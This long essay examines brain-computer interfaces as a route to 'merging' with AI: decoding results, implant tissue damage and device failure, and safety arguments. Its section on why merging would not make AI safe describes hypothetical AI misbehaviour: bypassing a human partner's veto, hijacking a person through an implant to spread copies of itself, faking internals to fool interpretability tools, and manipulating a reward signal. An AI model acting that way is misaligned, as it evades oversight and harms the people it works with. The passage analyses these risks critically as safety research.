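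Much of the recent progress in decoding heard speech turned out to be an artefact. In *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (2025), Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues decoded words from 723 people who were listening or reading. Their system processed all the words of a sentence together, in overlapping three-second stretches of recording. Jayalath and Parker Jones found in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) that the overlap revealed how long each word lasted, which helps identify words such as "the" that are usually short. When they ran the method on an artificial signal containing no brain data, it identified 22.0% of words correctly, compared with 22.3% for real recordings. An early version of Brain2Qwerty passed the same check, getting 34.9% of characters right from real recordings and only 6.8% from artificial ones.

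Jayalath and Parker Jones then decoded each word separately, using 66 hours of training data from one listener. With a 92-word vocabulary, they got 36.6% of words wrong when they combined five recordings of each word. With a single recording, they got 65.6% wrong, not far below the 73.8% for a language model with no brain data. They also gave the decoder the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence.

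*A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) offers a way to compare non-invasive systems with implants. Its measure is the chance that a decoder's vocabulary includes the word a person wants, multiplied by the information the decoder's output gives about words in that vocabulary. By this measure, the two speech implants with 125,000-word vocabularies convey 72% and 94% of the information in a person's choice of words. The non-invasive systems in the paper, all tested on speech or stories that people took in, convey 0.3% to 3.6%. Two of those scores may be too high because they come from the method with the timing flaw.

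Non-invasive systems still struggle to tell words apart, which Jayalath and colleagues attribute to the weaker signal outside the skull. An optimist could expect them to improve as quickly as implants did, since a landmark implant from 2021 scored 2.4% before a language model corrected its output, and implants reached 94% three years later. But the 2021 implant already identified its 50 words well, and most of the later gain came from adding vocabulary.

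Thought without movement or sound is the hardest case, and Conduit's vision depends on it. Kwon and colleagues had one man silently repeat digits 12,000 times, about five hours of trials, and their decoder picked the right digit 22.6% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. For N equally likely options and accuracy P, with errors spread evenly, each choice carries

I = log₂ N + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1)) bits.

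With N = 10 and P = 0.226, that is about 0.1 bits per digit, or 0.065 bits per second at the experiment's pace. Even this may overstate the method's performance, because each digit was on the screen while he repeated it, so the decoder may have detected his response to seeing the digit.

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) explains why progress here is slow. To train a decoder for spontaneous thoughts, researchers need recordings labelled with what the person was thinking at each moment, but producing those labels would require a decoder that already works. The study used silent reading as a substitute and decoded words better than chance from one reader's EEG. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) instead mapped MEG responses to imagined speech onto responses to heard speech, and also did better than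 chance on new people. Conduit's labels include text that people wrote, so its models would have to generalize from writing to thoughts that people don't write down.

| Study | Task | People | Hours per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brain-to-Text Decoding* | Typed | 35 | About 1 | 32% of characters wrong (MEG) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Typed | 9 | 10 | 39% of words wrong |
| Jayalath and Parker Jones | Heard | 1 | 66 (training) | 36.6% of words wrong, 92-word vocabulary, five recordings per word |
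| Marquardt and colleagues | Read silently | 1 | 49 | Better than chance |
| Kwon and colleagues | Thought, with the digit on screen | 1 | 5 | 77.4% of digits wrong (90% by guessing) |

### What would show that implants are unnecessary

A convincing test would use people who keep still and choose their own words, without seeing or hearing anything that could reveal those words. The decoder would have to work in real time on days it had not trained on, without being told when words begin. The researchers would also have to show that the same software fails on artificial signals. If the system got fewer than about 5% of words wrong at 20 words per minute, it would perform close to the typing implant, and many paralysed people would have good reason to refuse surgery. It would also have to work outside a shielded room. The Decoder reports that Meta's team is looking to portable MEG sensors that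 work at room temperature, and that half the usual number of sensors gave nearly full performance.

For healthy people, a non-surgical link should be compared with a microphone. Bashkansky's 2027 scene suggests a cheap experiment: have the same people direct the same AI agent on the same tasks, sometimes by headband and sometimes by voice. If they finish sooner or get results closer to what they wanted with the headband, that would be evidence that a non-surgical link can serve the version of merging that aims for a faster channel to AI. A deeper merger would also need a way to send information into the brain. To provide one, Merge or Subsense would first have to show that their molecules or particles work safely in a human brain.

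## The case that a merger would not make AI safe

Several writers on AI safety think that AI would be no safer even if a link between brain and computer lasted a lifetime, harmed nobody and carried information both ways. They argue that the link would change how quickly a person and an AI communicate but not what the AI aims to do. They dispute the fifth premise, that the joined system stays under human direction, and no clinical trial of an implant can settle that question.

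The longest list of objections is in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, who had looked for a detailed written case for implants as a safety measure and found nothing satisfactory. Niplav reports being neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, so readers have to judge the arguments on their logic. Most of them assume that a dangerous AI will be a maximiser, a system that pursues some goal as far as it can.

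### Merging as faster interaction

According to niplav, most proposals for merging amount to speeding up what people already do with computers. An implant could let someone rate an AI's answers, inspect its inner workings or study how it chooses its actions faster than they can with a keyboard. If none of these methods makes an AI safe at today's speed, using them faster won't help much.

The essay does sketch a few arrangements that offer more than quick typing. In one, designers remove the part of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as its long-term planning, and people with implants do that job instead. The AI would then depend on human thought to function. But this requires an AI whose planning can be separated from everything else it does, and niplav offers no design for one.

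Even a large speed-up may not last. Suppose that an implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI. If a supervisor and an AI both start at 10 on some scale of ability, the implant raises the supervisor to 20. Once the AI has doubled to 20 as well, they are level again, and after another doubling the AI is at 40 and the supervisor is behind. In general, if AI doubles in ability every d months, an implant that multiplies human ability by k buys

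d × log₂ k months.

If AI capability doubles every 12 months, a twofold gain in human ability would offset one year of AI progress, and a tenfold gain would offset 40 months. Musk expects AI to exceed human ability by at least a millionfold, which is about 20 doublings, and a twofold gain would offset one of them.

This arithmetic assumes that supervision has to improve as fast as the AI does. It may not have to, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. If the supervision needed grew only with the square root of the AI's ability, a twofold gain would cover a fourfold improvement in the AI, and the time gained would double. Implants could also improve, but to keep people level with AI they would have to double human ability as often as AI's ability doubles. The argument is therefore strong against keeping pace indefinitely but weaker against a temporary advantage, since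 an extra year could matter a great deal to researchers who were close to a solution.

### The human as the slow part

While an AI is worse than its human partner at most of a job, its mistakes hold the pair back, but once it is better, the human becomes the limit. Suppose a project needs nine hours of an AI's work and one hour of human decisions. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its share shrinks to about five minutes, but the human still needs an hour. An implant that doubles the person's speed cuts the total to about 35 minutes, but a competitor who lets the AI decide alone still finishes in less than a sixth of that time. niplav expects the gap to widen as AI systems develop concepts so alien that the systems have to translate them before a person can follow.

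Even Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast for the technology, wrote in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades, according to a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that a reader quotes under niplav's essay. The survey also raises a more hopeful possibility, though no existing implant resembles it. A prosthesis that used the brain's own architecture and gradually integrated with it could make a person more capable while preserving roughly human values.

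The bottleneck argument also depends on the fastest system winning. A law requiring human approval for certain decisions would remove a faster competitor's advantage wherever authorities could enforce it. But the law would then be keeping people in charge, and they could give their approval with a keyboard, without an implant.

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether implants could lead to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, and argues that the bottleneck is the brain itself. People sometimes cite the chapter as an argument against using implants to make AI safe, but as niplav points out, it isn't about that use of implants.

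Nick Bostrom thinks healthy people would accept the medical risks of a brain implant only for a very substantial gain, according to passages reproduced in a reader's comment under *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. He expects such a gain to be much harder to achieve than therapy, because a healthy person can already get most of the benefits by using an ordinary computer. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpreting them. He argues that more data would barely speed up thinking unless the machinery that interprets it also improved, and that machinery is almost the whole brain. An implant that could do all of its work would amount to a human-level AI, and surgery would be pointless, since "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone".

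Bostrom also doubts that people could download thoughts from one another. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thinks each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format.

Readers of the *Visualization* had two good replies. One was that the retina is an input channel, while people send out only a few bits per second, so output is easier to improve. Musk makes the same complaint, and Bostrom's figure doesn't refute it. The other was that hybrids could be useful in a transitional stage, while machines can imitate only some parts of the brain. A human and a machine together could then outperform either alone, much as a competent chess player with a laptop once beat far more powerful computers. But the partnership helps only while the player sees things that the program misses.

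### Why an AI might bypass its partner

A person who can veto an AI's actions is an obstacle to any goal that the person would veto. Any maximiser whose goals differ from its partner's will therefore do better if it can remove the partner's influence, even if it is not hostile towards people. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser.

Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on enhancing human intelligence, made the point more bluntly in a comment that a reader quotes under the essay. Creating an aligned AI through a brain interface, he wrote, "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.)

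Musk would answer that the AI is part of the person, just as the cortex and the limbic system are parts of the same mind. According to niplav, this comparison is "leaky" because the brain is not one optimiser joined to a cleverer one with different goals. The cortex and the limbic system also evolved in one body and die together, whereas an AI on remote computers would outlive its user.

Shulman's claim that a merger would be "superfluous" goes too far if alignment comes in degrees. An AI with nearly the right goals might accept correction on the rest, and a better link to the human brain could make the corrections more precise. Designers could also build a joint system that cannot act without its human half, like a safe that needs two keys. But an AI with bad goals could still try to change its human partner's mind.

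### Write access to the brain

niplav worries that an AI connected to an implant that stimulates the brain could hijack a person and use them to set up more copies of itself on other computers. People have some resistance to manipulation through speech and text because their ancestors long dealt with other people who tried it, but evolution has not prepared them for direct attacks on their neurons. Restricting the AI to a few brain regions would make the link less useful, and might not contain the damage, because the brain doesn't divide neatly into separate modules.

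No experiment has come close to using brain stimulation to install a belief or a decision, so the danger lies in future devices. But the more ambitious mergers would require those devices, and an implant that could give someone a new understanding of *Moby-Dick* could presumably also change their opinion of the AI.

A read-only implant would rule out this kind of takeover, as niplav accepts, but not manipulation through the eyes and ears. In one of the essay's examples, an AI has information about the tools people use to look inside it, and changes its internals so that the tools display signs of suffering, to win the inspector's sympathy. That trick works on someone without an implant, and a read-only implant might make it easier by showing the AI how its user was reacting from moment to moment.

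### Which researchers would benefit

Implants that make people think or work faster would also help those building more powerful AI. Safety research and capability research would both speed up, and niplav puts the expected net benefit at zero unless implants make people wiser as well as cleverer. The net effect could even be negative, since faster research on both sides leaves less time for slow processes such as legislation. But if safety work depends more on human insight and capability work more on computing power, making people cleverer would help safety more than capability. niplav also considers that wisdom may not be a separate quality, in which case people who could take in more information might find the arguments about AI risk more convincing.

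The best reply is that safety researchers could get the implants first. According to niplav, implants could be a pivotal tool if a company committed to alignment had a strong lead and supplied only groups working on alignment. Even a modest gain might then matter, because it would shift the balance toward safety research. But the most likely suppliers, Neuralink and Merge Labs, both have ties to companies that build AI.

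After collecting the arguments, niplav raised an earlier estimate of the value of implant research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but warned that little thought had gone into the number. The essay still ranks implants below interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and treats interpretability as the standard any other approach to alignment has to beat.

### Teaching AI from brain data

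Implants could also contribute to alignment without any merger. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long proposed using brain recordings to teach AI what people value. AI developers now rely mostly on what people write and how they rate answers. Half an hour of answering questions would produce far more data if a device recorded the person's brain while they answered, and some of that data might capture reactions that are hard to put into words. An AI could learn to imitate the recordings along with the sentences, treat them as a more detailed form of approval than a yes or no, or use them to narrow down what the person values. These uses require only a device that reads brain activity, possibly from outside the skull. Long left open whether brain recordings would work better than asking people to rate things from 1 to 10.

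Donoso (2026) formalizes the idea in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. A person's observable actions all start in brain activity, so brain recordings could contain information that never reaches those actions, such as how confident someone was in a choice or how much effort it took. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, suggests saving this scarce data for the most valuable steps in training, including the step that now uses human ratings.

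Sixteen researchers and specialists discussed such ideas for two hours in January 2023. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* sorts their proposals into six groups:

- extracting human knowledge from brain recordings
- enhancing people
- studying how people form values
- interleaving human and AI thinking, which the participants called "cyborgism"
- emulating whole brains on computers
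- using brain signals as a reward for AI

The participants ranked six groups of approaches. They judged the ones most likely to help alignment to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop, so these might arrive after AGI. They also thought cyborgism, the group closest to a merger, would be slow and hard to achieve, but did not expect a similarly large benefit from it. These rankings are quick judgements by a small group, and the organisers ranked the costs themselves because nobody volunteered to do it.

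The main objection to learning values from brain data is that it may solve the wrong problem. A sceptical reply in *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, an online forum exchange, argues that the hard part of alignment is "making cognition aimable at all", not getting AI to understand human values. An AI could understand what people want without pursuing it, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes and still act against them.

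Long's proposal has a partial answer to this objection, because developers use human approval to shape what an AI does as well as what it knows. If the approval signal is a poor guide to what people want, a better one should help. But an AI that learns to maximise a signal of satisfaction has a reason to produce that signal by any available means, and if it could alter brain activity, it could produce the signal directly.

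### What the experiments have found

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a brief, involuntary response that an EEG cap can detect. Robotics researchers have used this response as feedback, so that a robot learns what the person watching it considers an error without anyone pressing a button. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that earlier systems often reduced the response to a yes-or-no error signal, and that many had to be adjusted for each user.

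In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to AI-made images. Ten volunteers wearing EEG caps judged images as satisfactory or not, and software predicted their verdicts with 81% accuracy from two seconds of recording that ended just before they pressed the button. The team then used the software to trigger revisions. Whenever it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the image generator made a new image. The share of images that satisfied the user rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with the much weaker Stable Diffusion XL.

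These figures compare a first attempt with the result of several. If every new attempt had the same 65% chance of success, a user with a "try again" button would be satisfied about 88% of the time within two attempts and 96% within three. A button press would also provide more information, at one bit, than a yes-or-no EEG reading that is right 81% of the time, which provides about 0.29 bits. EEG could be a real gain for someone too paralysed to press a button, which is the use the team has in mind, but this isn't evidence that it conveys preferences better than asking. The loop also left the image generators themselves unchanged, so they learned nothing about human values.

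Other teams have changed the models. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained speech models to predict the fMRI scans of three people listening to about 16 hours of stories. "Brain alignment" here means how well a model's internal activity predicts a brain's, not whether the model has good aims. The models became up to 50% better at predicting brain activity, even for people whose scans they had not trained on, and better at recognising speech sounds and types of sentence. With enough data, they matched speech models trained on the internal activity of the language model Llama 2, a method that needs no brain scanner.

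In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried the reverse. They trained language models to predict brain activity badly while staying equally good at predicting text, and compared them with models that had gone through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order. On more than 200 sets of language tests, the first group did worse overall, although the effect was not clear for GPT-2, one of the three models. Models trained to predict brain activity well beat the shuffled controls in every setting, but did not always beat the original model. All of these tests measured language skill. So far, brain data has improved AI's abilities more than its goals, which fits niplav's worry about speeding up capability research.

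The most direct test of the values idea found no benefit. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained four language models on fMRI scans of people judging how wrong various actions were, and on ETHICS, a set of questions about right and wrong. Adding the scans did not reliably improve the models' answers. RoBERTa-large's average score rose from 79.0% to 80.6% with the scans, but DeBERTa's fell from 64.1% to 52.9%, and both models' scores varied widely from run to run. The scans also did not make the models' internal activity significantly more like the brain's.

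This test was weak because the models were small and already old, the scans were few, and fMRI is slow and blurred. A success would also have had limited meaning, because answering moral questions correctly depends on knowledge, and the sceptics doubt that knowledge is what AI lacks.

Better data could change the result. Donoso rates the quantity of existing research on brain signals of value as low, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) judges some of the most useful applications of neuroscience to AI safety infeasible for now because of a lack of tools and data. A single large model of brain activity needs tens of thousands of hours of recordings, according to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026). Conduit collected 10,000 hours in six months, which suggests that companies could collect that much with headsets, so this route to safer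 AI may not need implants.

### Which objections apply to which kind of merging

Two of the objections apply to all three meanings of merging. First, a fixed gain in communication speed, in intelligence or in the human half of a joint system stops being enough as AI improves. Second, any device that helps safety researchers will also help capability researchers, unless someone keeps it from them.

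The objection that a merger would only speed up interaction between humans and AI applies only to proposals for a faster channel. Enhancement would change the person, and a joint system would change how the AI makes decisions. Hijacking through electrodes is a risk for enhancement and joint systems, but not for a channel that only reads brain signals.

The human is an unavoidable bottleneck only in a joint system, where the AI needs a person in order to act. If the implant is just a faster channel, a misaligned AI could ignore its user, as it could ignore someone typing. The incentive to bypass the human is also strongest in a joint system, which is awkward for the alignment argument because it has the most to gain from that kind of system.

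## How the brain and an implanted electrode damage each other

The first premise behind merging is that implants can last, and the damage that threatens their durability begins during surgery. Pushing an electrode into the brain injures the tissue, which keeps reacting for as long as the electrode stays there. This reaction is called the foreign body response, and part of it attacks the electrode. Most of the human evidence concerns the rigid Utah array, because surgeons have been implanting and removing it the longest.

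### From torn vessels to a scar

The cortex is so full of capillaries that inserting an electrode tears some of them even if the surgeon avoids every large artery and vein, according to *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* (2026). The capillary walls form the blood–brain barrier, which normally keeps blood proteins and most immune cells out of the brain. When they tear, proteins leak out and coat the electrode within seconds to minutes. One of these proteins, fibrinogen, can change shape as it sticks to the electrode and expose sites that immune cells bind to (He, Ma and colleagues, *Molecular Mechanisms of Foreign Body Responses to Neural Electrodes*, 2026).

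Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, start reaching towards the electrode as little as 30 minutes after it goes in and become fully active over the next few hours (*Bioactive Neuroelectronic Interfaces*). They normally swallow debris, but an electrode is far too big. The failed attempt can keep them inflamed long after the original injury (He and colleagues), and they go on releasing reactive oxygen and signalling molecules that harm nearby neurons.

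Astrocytes, the brain's star-shaped support cells, respond within a week, according to *Longitudinal changes in electrophysiology and widefield calcium imaging following electrode implantation*. The leaked fibrinogen helps trigger this response (*Engineering strategies towards overcoming bleeding and glial scar formation around neural probes*, 2022). Over the following weeks, the astrocytes swell, multiply and pack together with microglia and fibrous material into a sheath around the electrode called the glial scar. The scar seals off dead tissue and limits the spread of damage, but it also stops nerve fibres from growing back towards the electrode.

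A different kind of scar forms from the meninges, the membranes that cover the brain. They produce collagen, a tough fibrous protein, which can grow under the base of a Utah array and lift it. In *Scanning electron microscopy of chronically implanted intracortical microelectrode arrays in non-human primates*, Barrese, Aceros and Donoghue (2016) examined the brains of monkeys that had been implanted for up to 1,051 days. By then the needle tracks had almost vanished from the cortex but were visible in the fibrous tissue around the array, which suggests that the array had risen out of the brain. In *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* (2023), new tissue had almost completely covered the arrays of two monkeys after three to three and a half years. The signals from the arrays had weakened, and fewer electrodes could make the monkeys see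 spots of light.

Bleeding and inflammation weaken the signal by killing some neurons and may silence others. A scar or a lifted array weakens it by moving the surviving neurons further from the electrode. By the formula from Marblestone and colleagues, a neuron 50 micrometres from the contact produces at most about 170 millionths of a volt. If scar tissue pushes the neuron back to 80 micrometres, that maximum drops to about 57 millionths. At 110 micrometres it is about 20 millionths, roughly level with the background noise.

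The brain also moves constantly, shifting with each heartbeat, breath and turn of the head, while a bundle of wires tethers the array to a connector on the skull. A typical electrode is about 100 million times stiffer than brain tissue, so the tissue stretches when the two move against each other. In *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles*, Forrest, Kunigk and colleagues (2025) simulated an array shifting sideways by 10 micrometres and found the most strain around the needles at its edges and corners. They then compared the model with real recordings. On four arrays in the motor cortex of two people, electrodes in high-strain positions tended to record smaller spikes. In the visual cortex of two monkeys, however, one measure of signal quality was better where the predicted strain was higher. Insertion may also damage the blood supply around edge and inner needles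 to different degrees, so the human result is consistent with movement prolonging the irritation but doesn't establish it.

### Whether the scar is to blame

Several studies don't fit many researchers' assumption that signals fade because the scar insulates the electrode. Barrese, Aceros and Donoghue found that glial scarring appeared in the first few months but did not prevent useful recordings for several years, and that few neurons had died. In *Comprehensive Analysis of Tissue Preservation and Recording Quality from Chronic Multielectrode Implants*, Freire and colleagues (2011) found well-preserved tissue and very little cell death around tungsten electrodes. They could still detect signals after six months, but from significantly fewer neurons. Poor recordings occur even when the device seems sound and the tissue looks healthy, according to *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility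 Studies of Neural Implants* (2023).

The best evidence on the other side comes from observing the tissue as it changes. In *Longitudinal multimodal assessment of neurodegeneration and vascular remodeling correlated with signal degradation*, Solarana, Ye and colleagues (2020) imaged neurons and blood vessels in living mice through a window in the skull and found that changes in both correlated with signal loss.

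The two sets of results are compatible if the injury from inserting the electrode does much of the harm. A torn vessel can starve neurons and also start a scar, so a thick scar would often accompany a weak signal without causing it. Neurons can also survive but stop working normally. *Neuronal functional connectivity is impaired in a layer dependent manner* (2024) reports weakened links between neurons near long-term implants in mice, which would not show up in a count of living cells. The scar probably weakens the signal somewhat, if only by adding distance between the neurons and the electrode, but preventing it would not save neurons that die when the electrode goes in.

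### How the device fails

To make a Utah array, manufacturers etch needles out of a silicon and glass base, coat the tips with platinum or iridium oxide, and cover everything except the tips with parylene, a thin plastic insulation. If the parylene cracks or peels, current passes through the gap as well as the tip. The electrode then averages activity over a larger area, and a single neuron's spike stands out less.

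The metal can also crack or flake off. In *Quantifying physical degradation alongside recording and stimulation performance of 980 intracortical microelectrodes*, Bjånes, Kellis and colleagues (2025) suggest that the damage might spread when fluid gets through a hole in the metal and dissolves the silicon underneath. The unsupported metal would flake away, and then the needle itself would erode. They propose laboratory corrosion tests to check this.

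The immune response probably speeds up the wear. Barrese, Aceros and Donoghue suspect that oxygen radicals from immune cells attack both the metal and the insulation, and they often saw tissue growing into the defects. *Overcoming failure* (2025), a review of implant failures, reports that substances from immune cells can oxidise electrode surfaces and crack the insulation on wires.

Damage of this kind is common. For *Material damage to multielectrode arrays after electrolytic lesioning is insignificant*, Tor, Clarke and colleagues (2026) photographed eight Utah arrays that had spent between 594 and 2,680 days in the motor cortex of four monkeys. The metal coating had cracked on 62.5% of the electrodes, the tip had broken on 30.3%, and the parylene had cracked on 29.2% and peeled on 7.8%. The shaft had also snapped on 15.2%, but this may have happened during removal, since the team had noticed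 no loss of signal from those electrodes beforehand. The outermost electrodes were in the worst condition, which may also explain why Forrest and colleagues found weaker signals at the edges.

Connectors and wires tend to fail suddenly. In a classic study, researchers implanted 78 silicon arrays in 27 monkeys from 1996 onwards. By the time they published their results in 2013, 62 of the arrays had failed completely, more than half of those within a year. Sudden mechanical faults caused 48% of the failures, and 83% of these faults (about 40% of all failures) involved the connector. Biological causes accounted for 24%, most often tissue from the meninges pushing the array away from the brain. Newer wireless implants that sit under the skin should avoid some of these failures because they have no plug to break.

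In the monkey arrays that did not fail suddenly, the signal declined slowly, at a rate that suggested it would disappear completely after about eight years. The researchers thought failing insulation was the main cause, because the electrodes' impedance was falling along with the signal.

### What a change in impedance means

Impedance is an electrode's resistance to alternating current. Researchers measure it by passing a tiny current through the electrode, usually one that alternates 1,000 times a second. It is one of the few checks they can make on an electrode while it is inside someone's brain.

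Impedance usually rises in the first weeks after surgery and then falls for months or years. The usual explanation for the rise is that cells and proteins crowd around the tip and obstruct the current. The fall suggests that current is also flowing through another path, such as a crack in the insulation. If the tip alone measures 600 kilohms (thousand ohms) and a crack opens a second path of 600 kilohms, the reading drops to about 300 kilohms, even though the tip hasn't changed.

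Tissue can lower impedance as well. *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex* (Woeppel, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in rats, in which electrodes completely wrapped in fibrous tissue had lower impedance than partly wrapped ones. Collagen conducts better than tissue packed with cells, and an array that has lifted may leave fluid-filled gaps around its needles. A leaking seal around the wires could also lower impedance. Falling impedance is therefore weaker evidence of insulation damage than the monkey researchers thought in 2013. Measurements at many frequencies might separate these causes, but the equipment Woeppel's team used could measure at only one frequency.

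Impedance is also an unreliable guide to how well an electrode records. Bjånes and colleagues found that signals were clearer on iridium oxide electrodes with higher impedance, but on platinum electrodes with lower impedance. Impedance tracked visible damage closely on iridium oxide and only weakly on platinum.

### What human tissue and removed arrays show

Researchers can rarely examine the brain tissue around a human implant. *Neuropathological effects of chronically implanted, intracortical microelectrodes in a tetraplegic patient* (Szymanski, Kellis and colleagues, 2021) describes the tissue under two of a 64-year-old participant's three Utah arrays. The participant had died of pneumonia, unrelated to the implants, seven months after surgery.

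One array was in a region at the back of the brain that helps to plan movement. A third of its 96 channels picked up spikes in at least a fifth of the recording sessions, and its signals improved over the seven months. But the tissue beneath it was inflamed and scarred, and the corner of the array that recorded worst lay over a patch of small bleeds. The other array, in the area for touch, picked up spikes that often on only two channels, and current through it never produced a sensation. Parts of the cortex and white matter beneath it had died.

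Surgeons drive a Utah array into the brain with a compressed-air hammer. The touch array needed three strokes and the others two, and the membrane under it looked unusually thick. The touch array recorded poorly from the start, so Szymanski and colleagues blame most of the damage on the insertion. Their surgeons have since started using equipment that holds the array and hammer steady. This was one patient, and the damage covered only a few square millimetres. But a healthy volunteer with the same result would have lost working tissue to a device that barely records, and replacing a worn-out array requires another insertion.

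Woeppel and colleagues examined arrays that surgeons had removed from two living people. They compared two platinum arrays from each person:

| Share of electrodes with | After 182 days | After about 980 days |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged tips | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Damaged shafts or insulation | 1.8% | 15.2% |
| A covering of tissue | 50% | 72.4% |

All three figures are higher for the longer implantation, but each column describes a single person, so some of the difference may be unrelated to time. The tissue figures are the least reliable. The 50% is the average of one array with tissue on every electrode and one with none. On the covered array, the blood vessels in the tissue matched a picture of the brain's surface taken before implantation, so at least some of the tissue was ordinary membrane that had come out with the array.

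A two-way merger would also need electrodes that can deliver current for years without wearing out. The person with the shorter implantation had two more arrays, with iridium oxide tips, which delivered current in seven sessions. The team found damage on 21 of the 28 tips it could assess on one array, and on 2 of 28 on the other. The damaged tips recorded as well as the intact ones. Bjånes and colleagues later studied three arrays that had delivered far more current over 956 days. They found no link between the amount of current and the amount of damage, and 61 of 72 electrodes could still produce a sensation at the end.

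In the same study, the largest examination of human arrays described here, six experts scored electron microscope images of 980 electrodes. The electrodes came from ten arrays that had spent 956 to 2,130 days in three people's brains and one that had never left its packaging. The unused array had hardly any damage. On the implanted platinum arrays, most kinds of damage were worse after more than five years than after less than three.

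Visible damage was a poor predictor of failure, however. Of 389 platinum electrodes from the arrays that had been in place for more than five years, 150 had severe damage of at least one kind, and 45 of those still recorded clear spikes just before removal. Of 293 platinum electrodes removed from one participant after 956 days, 94 had severe damage, and 53 of those still recorded well. In that participant, more damage went with clearer signals, partly because the most damaged platinum array also recorded well. A small patch of remaining metal may be enough to pick up a spike, or the microscope may have missed intact metal on the far side of the needle.

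In the same participant, the iridium oxide electrodes had more damage than the platinum ones but were twice as likely to detect spikes clearly (67 of 96, compared with 97 of 288). The metal may not explain the difference, because the iridium oxide arrays were in the brain's touch area and the platinum ones were in the motor cortex.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is a thinner, more flexible electrode. *Enhanced Performance of Novel Amorphous Silicon Carbide Microelectrode Arrays* (2025), which tests a new material in rats, links the early injury to the device's size and the long-term reaction to its stiffness. A thinner shaft is both smaller and more flexible. Halving the thickness cuts resistance to bending to about an eighth, so even a fairly stiff material can move with the brain if it is thin enough. Neuralink's polymer threads rely on this, although some pulled out of the tissue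 in the company's first participant.

Coatings are meant to act on later steps in the response. Some keep blood proteins from sticking to the electrode, some carry molecules that help neurons survive, and others slowly release drugs. He et al. caution that materials that work well in laboratory dishes often work less well in a living brain, where there is also bleeding, movement and immune cells arriving from the blood. They also advise against trying to eliminate the scar, since a modest one protects the surrounding tissue.

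The anti-inflammatory steroid dexamethasone is hard to deliver to the right place for long enough. An earlier version of *Dexamethasone-loaded platelet-inspired nanoparticles improve intracortical microelectrode recording performance* notes that a short course through the whole body may not improve long-term recording, and that a long course has too many side effects. The research team instead loaded the drug into particles that imitate platelets, the blood cells that plug wounds. The particles gather at torn vessels, where they help stop the bleeding and release the drug. The 2025 version reports that this improved recordings.

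*Bacteria invade the brain following intracortical microelectrode implantation, inducing gut-brain axis disruption* (2025) reports bacterial DNA sequences, some from gut species, in the brains of mice with implants. Antibiotics reduced the bacteria and improved recordings for a while, but long-term treatment made the recordings worse.

None of these results shows that any remedy works for years in people. In a July 2026 review of the field, He and colleagues still count the foreign body response as a major constraint on long-term performance. The arrays that survived for more than five years in people were standard platinum ones, so their survival is evidence for the basic design, not for the newer coatings or drugs. Much of the research on remedies uses mice and rats, which live for only two or three years. Even a treatment that protected an electrode for a rat's whole life would not show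 that it could last the decades a healthy user might want.

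## How long rigid electrode arrays have worked in people

Damage to a removed array is a poor guide to whether it was still working, so recordings made while people were using the arrays are better evidence. The largest collection of these is from BrainGate, a US research programme that has implanted Utah arrays in paralysed people since 2004. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reviews the recordings from the first 14 participants, who had 20 arrays between them. The shortest implant lasted 296 days and the longest 2,780 days, or 7.6 years.

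Nearly every earlier report on long-term performance in people covered only one or two participants. Teams are more likely to write up their successes, so the study removes one source of bias by including everyone who joined the trial between 2004 and 2019. However, the investigators were assessing their own trial, and Francis Willett, who supervised the study, is an inventor on intellectual property licensed to Neuralink and to Blackrock Neurotech, which makes the arrays.

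### How many electrodes kept detecting neurons

An array's yield is the share of its electrodes that detect neurons firing. Hahn's team took one recording, usually at least five minutes long, from each of 2,319 sessions. They counted an electrode as working if its voltage dipped to 4.5 times the usual noise level more than twice a second. Random noise alone would reach that level less than once every five seconds, so the test mostly picks out real firing, though it doesn't distinguish one neuron from several.

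The average yield was 35.6%, or about 34 of the 96 electrodes on an array. It fell from 41% in the first three months of recording to 34% in the last three, so the number of working electrodes dropped by about a sixth over an average of 2.8 years. The spikes also became smaller, but the background noise shrank at a similar rate, so the spikes stood out about as clearly as before.

Individual arrays varied widely around the average. Two participants' arrays gained working electrodes over time, and many others held steady or declined slowly. Yield fell sharply within a year in three people and was very low from the start in a fourth.

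### Early failures

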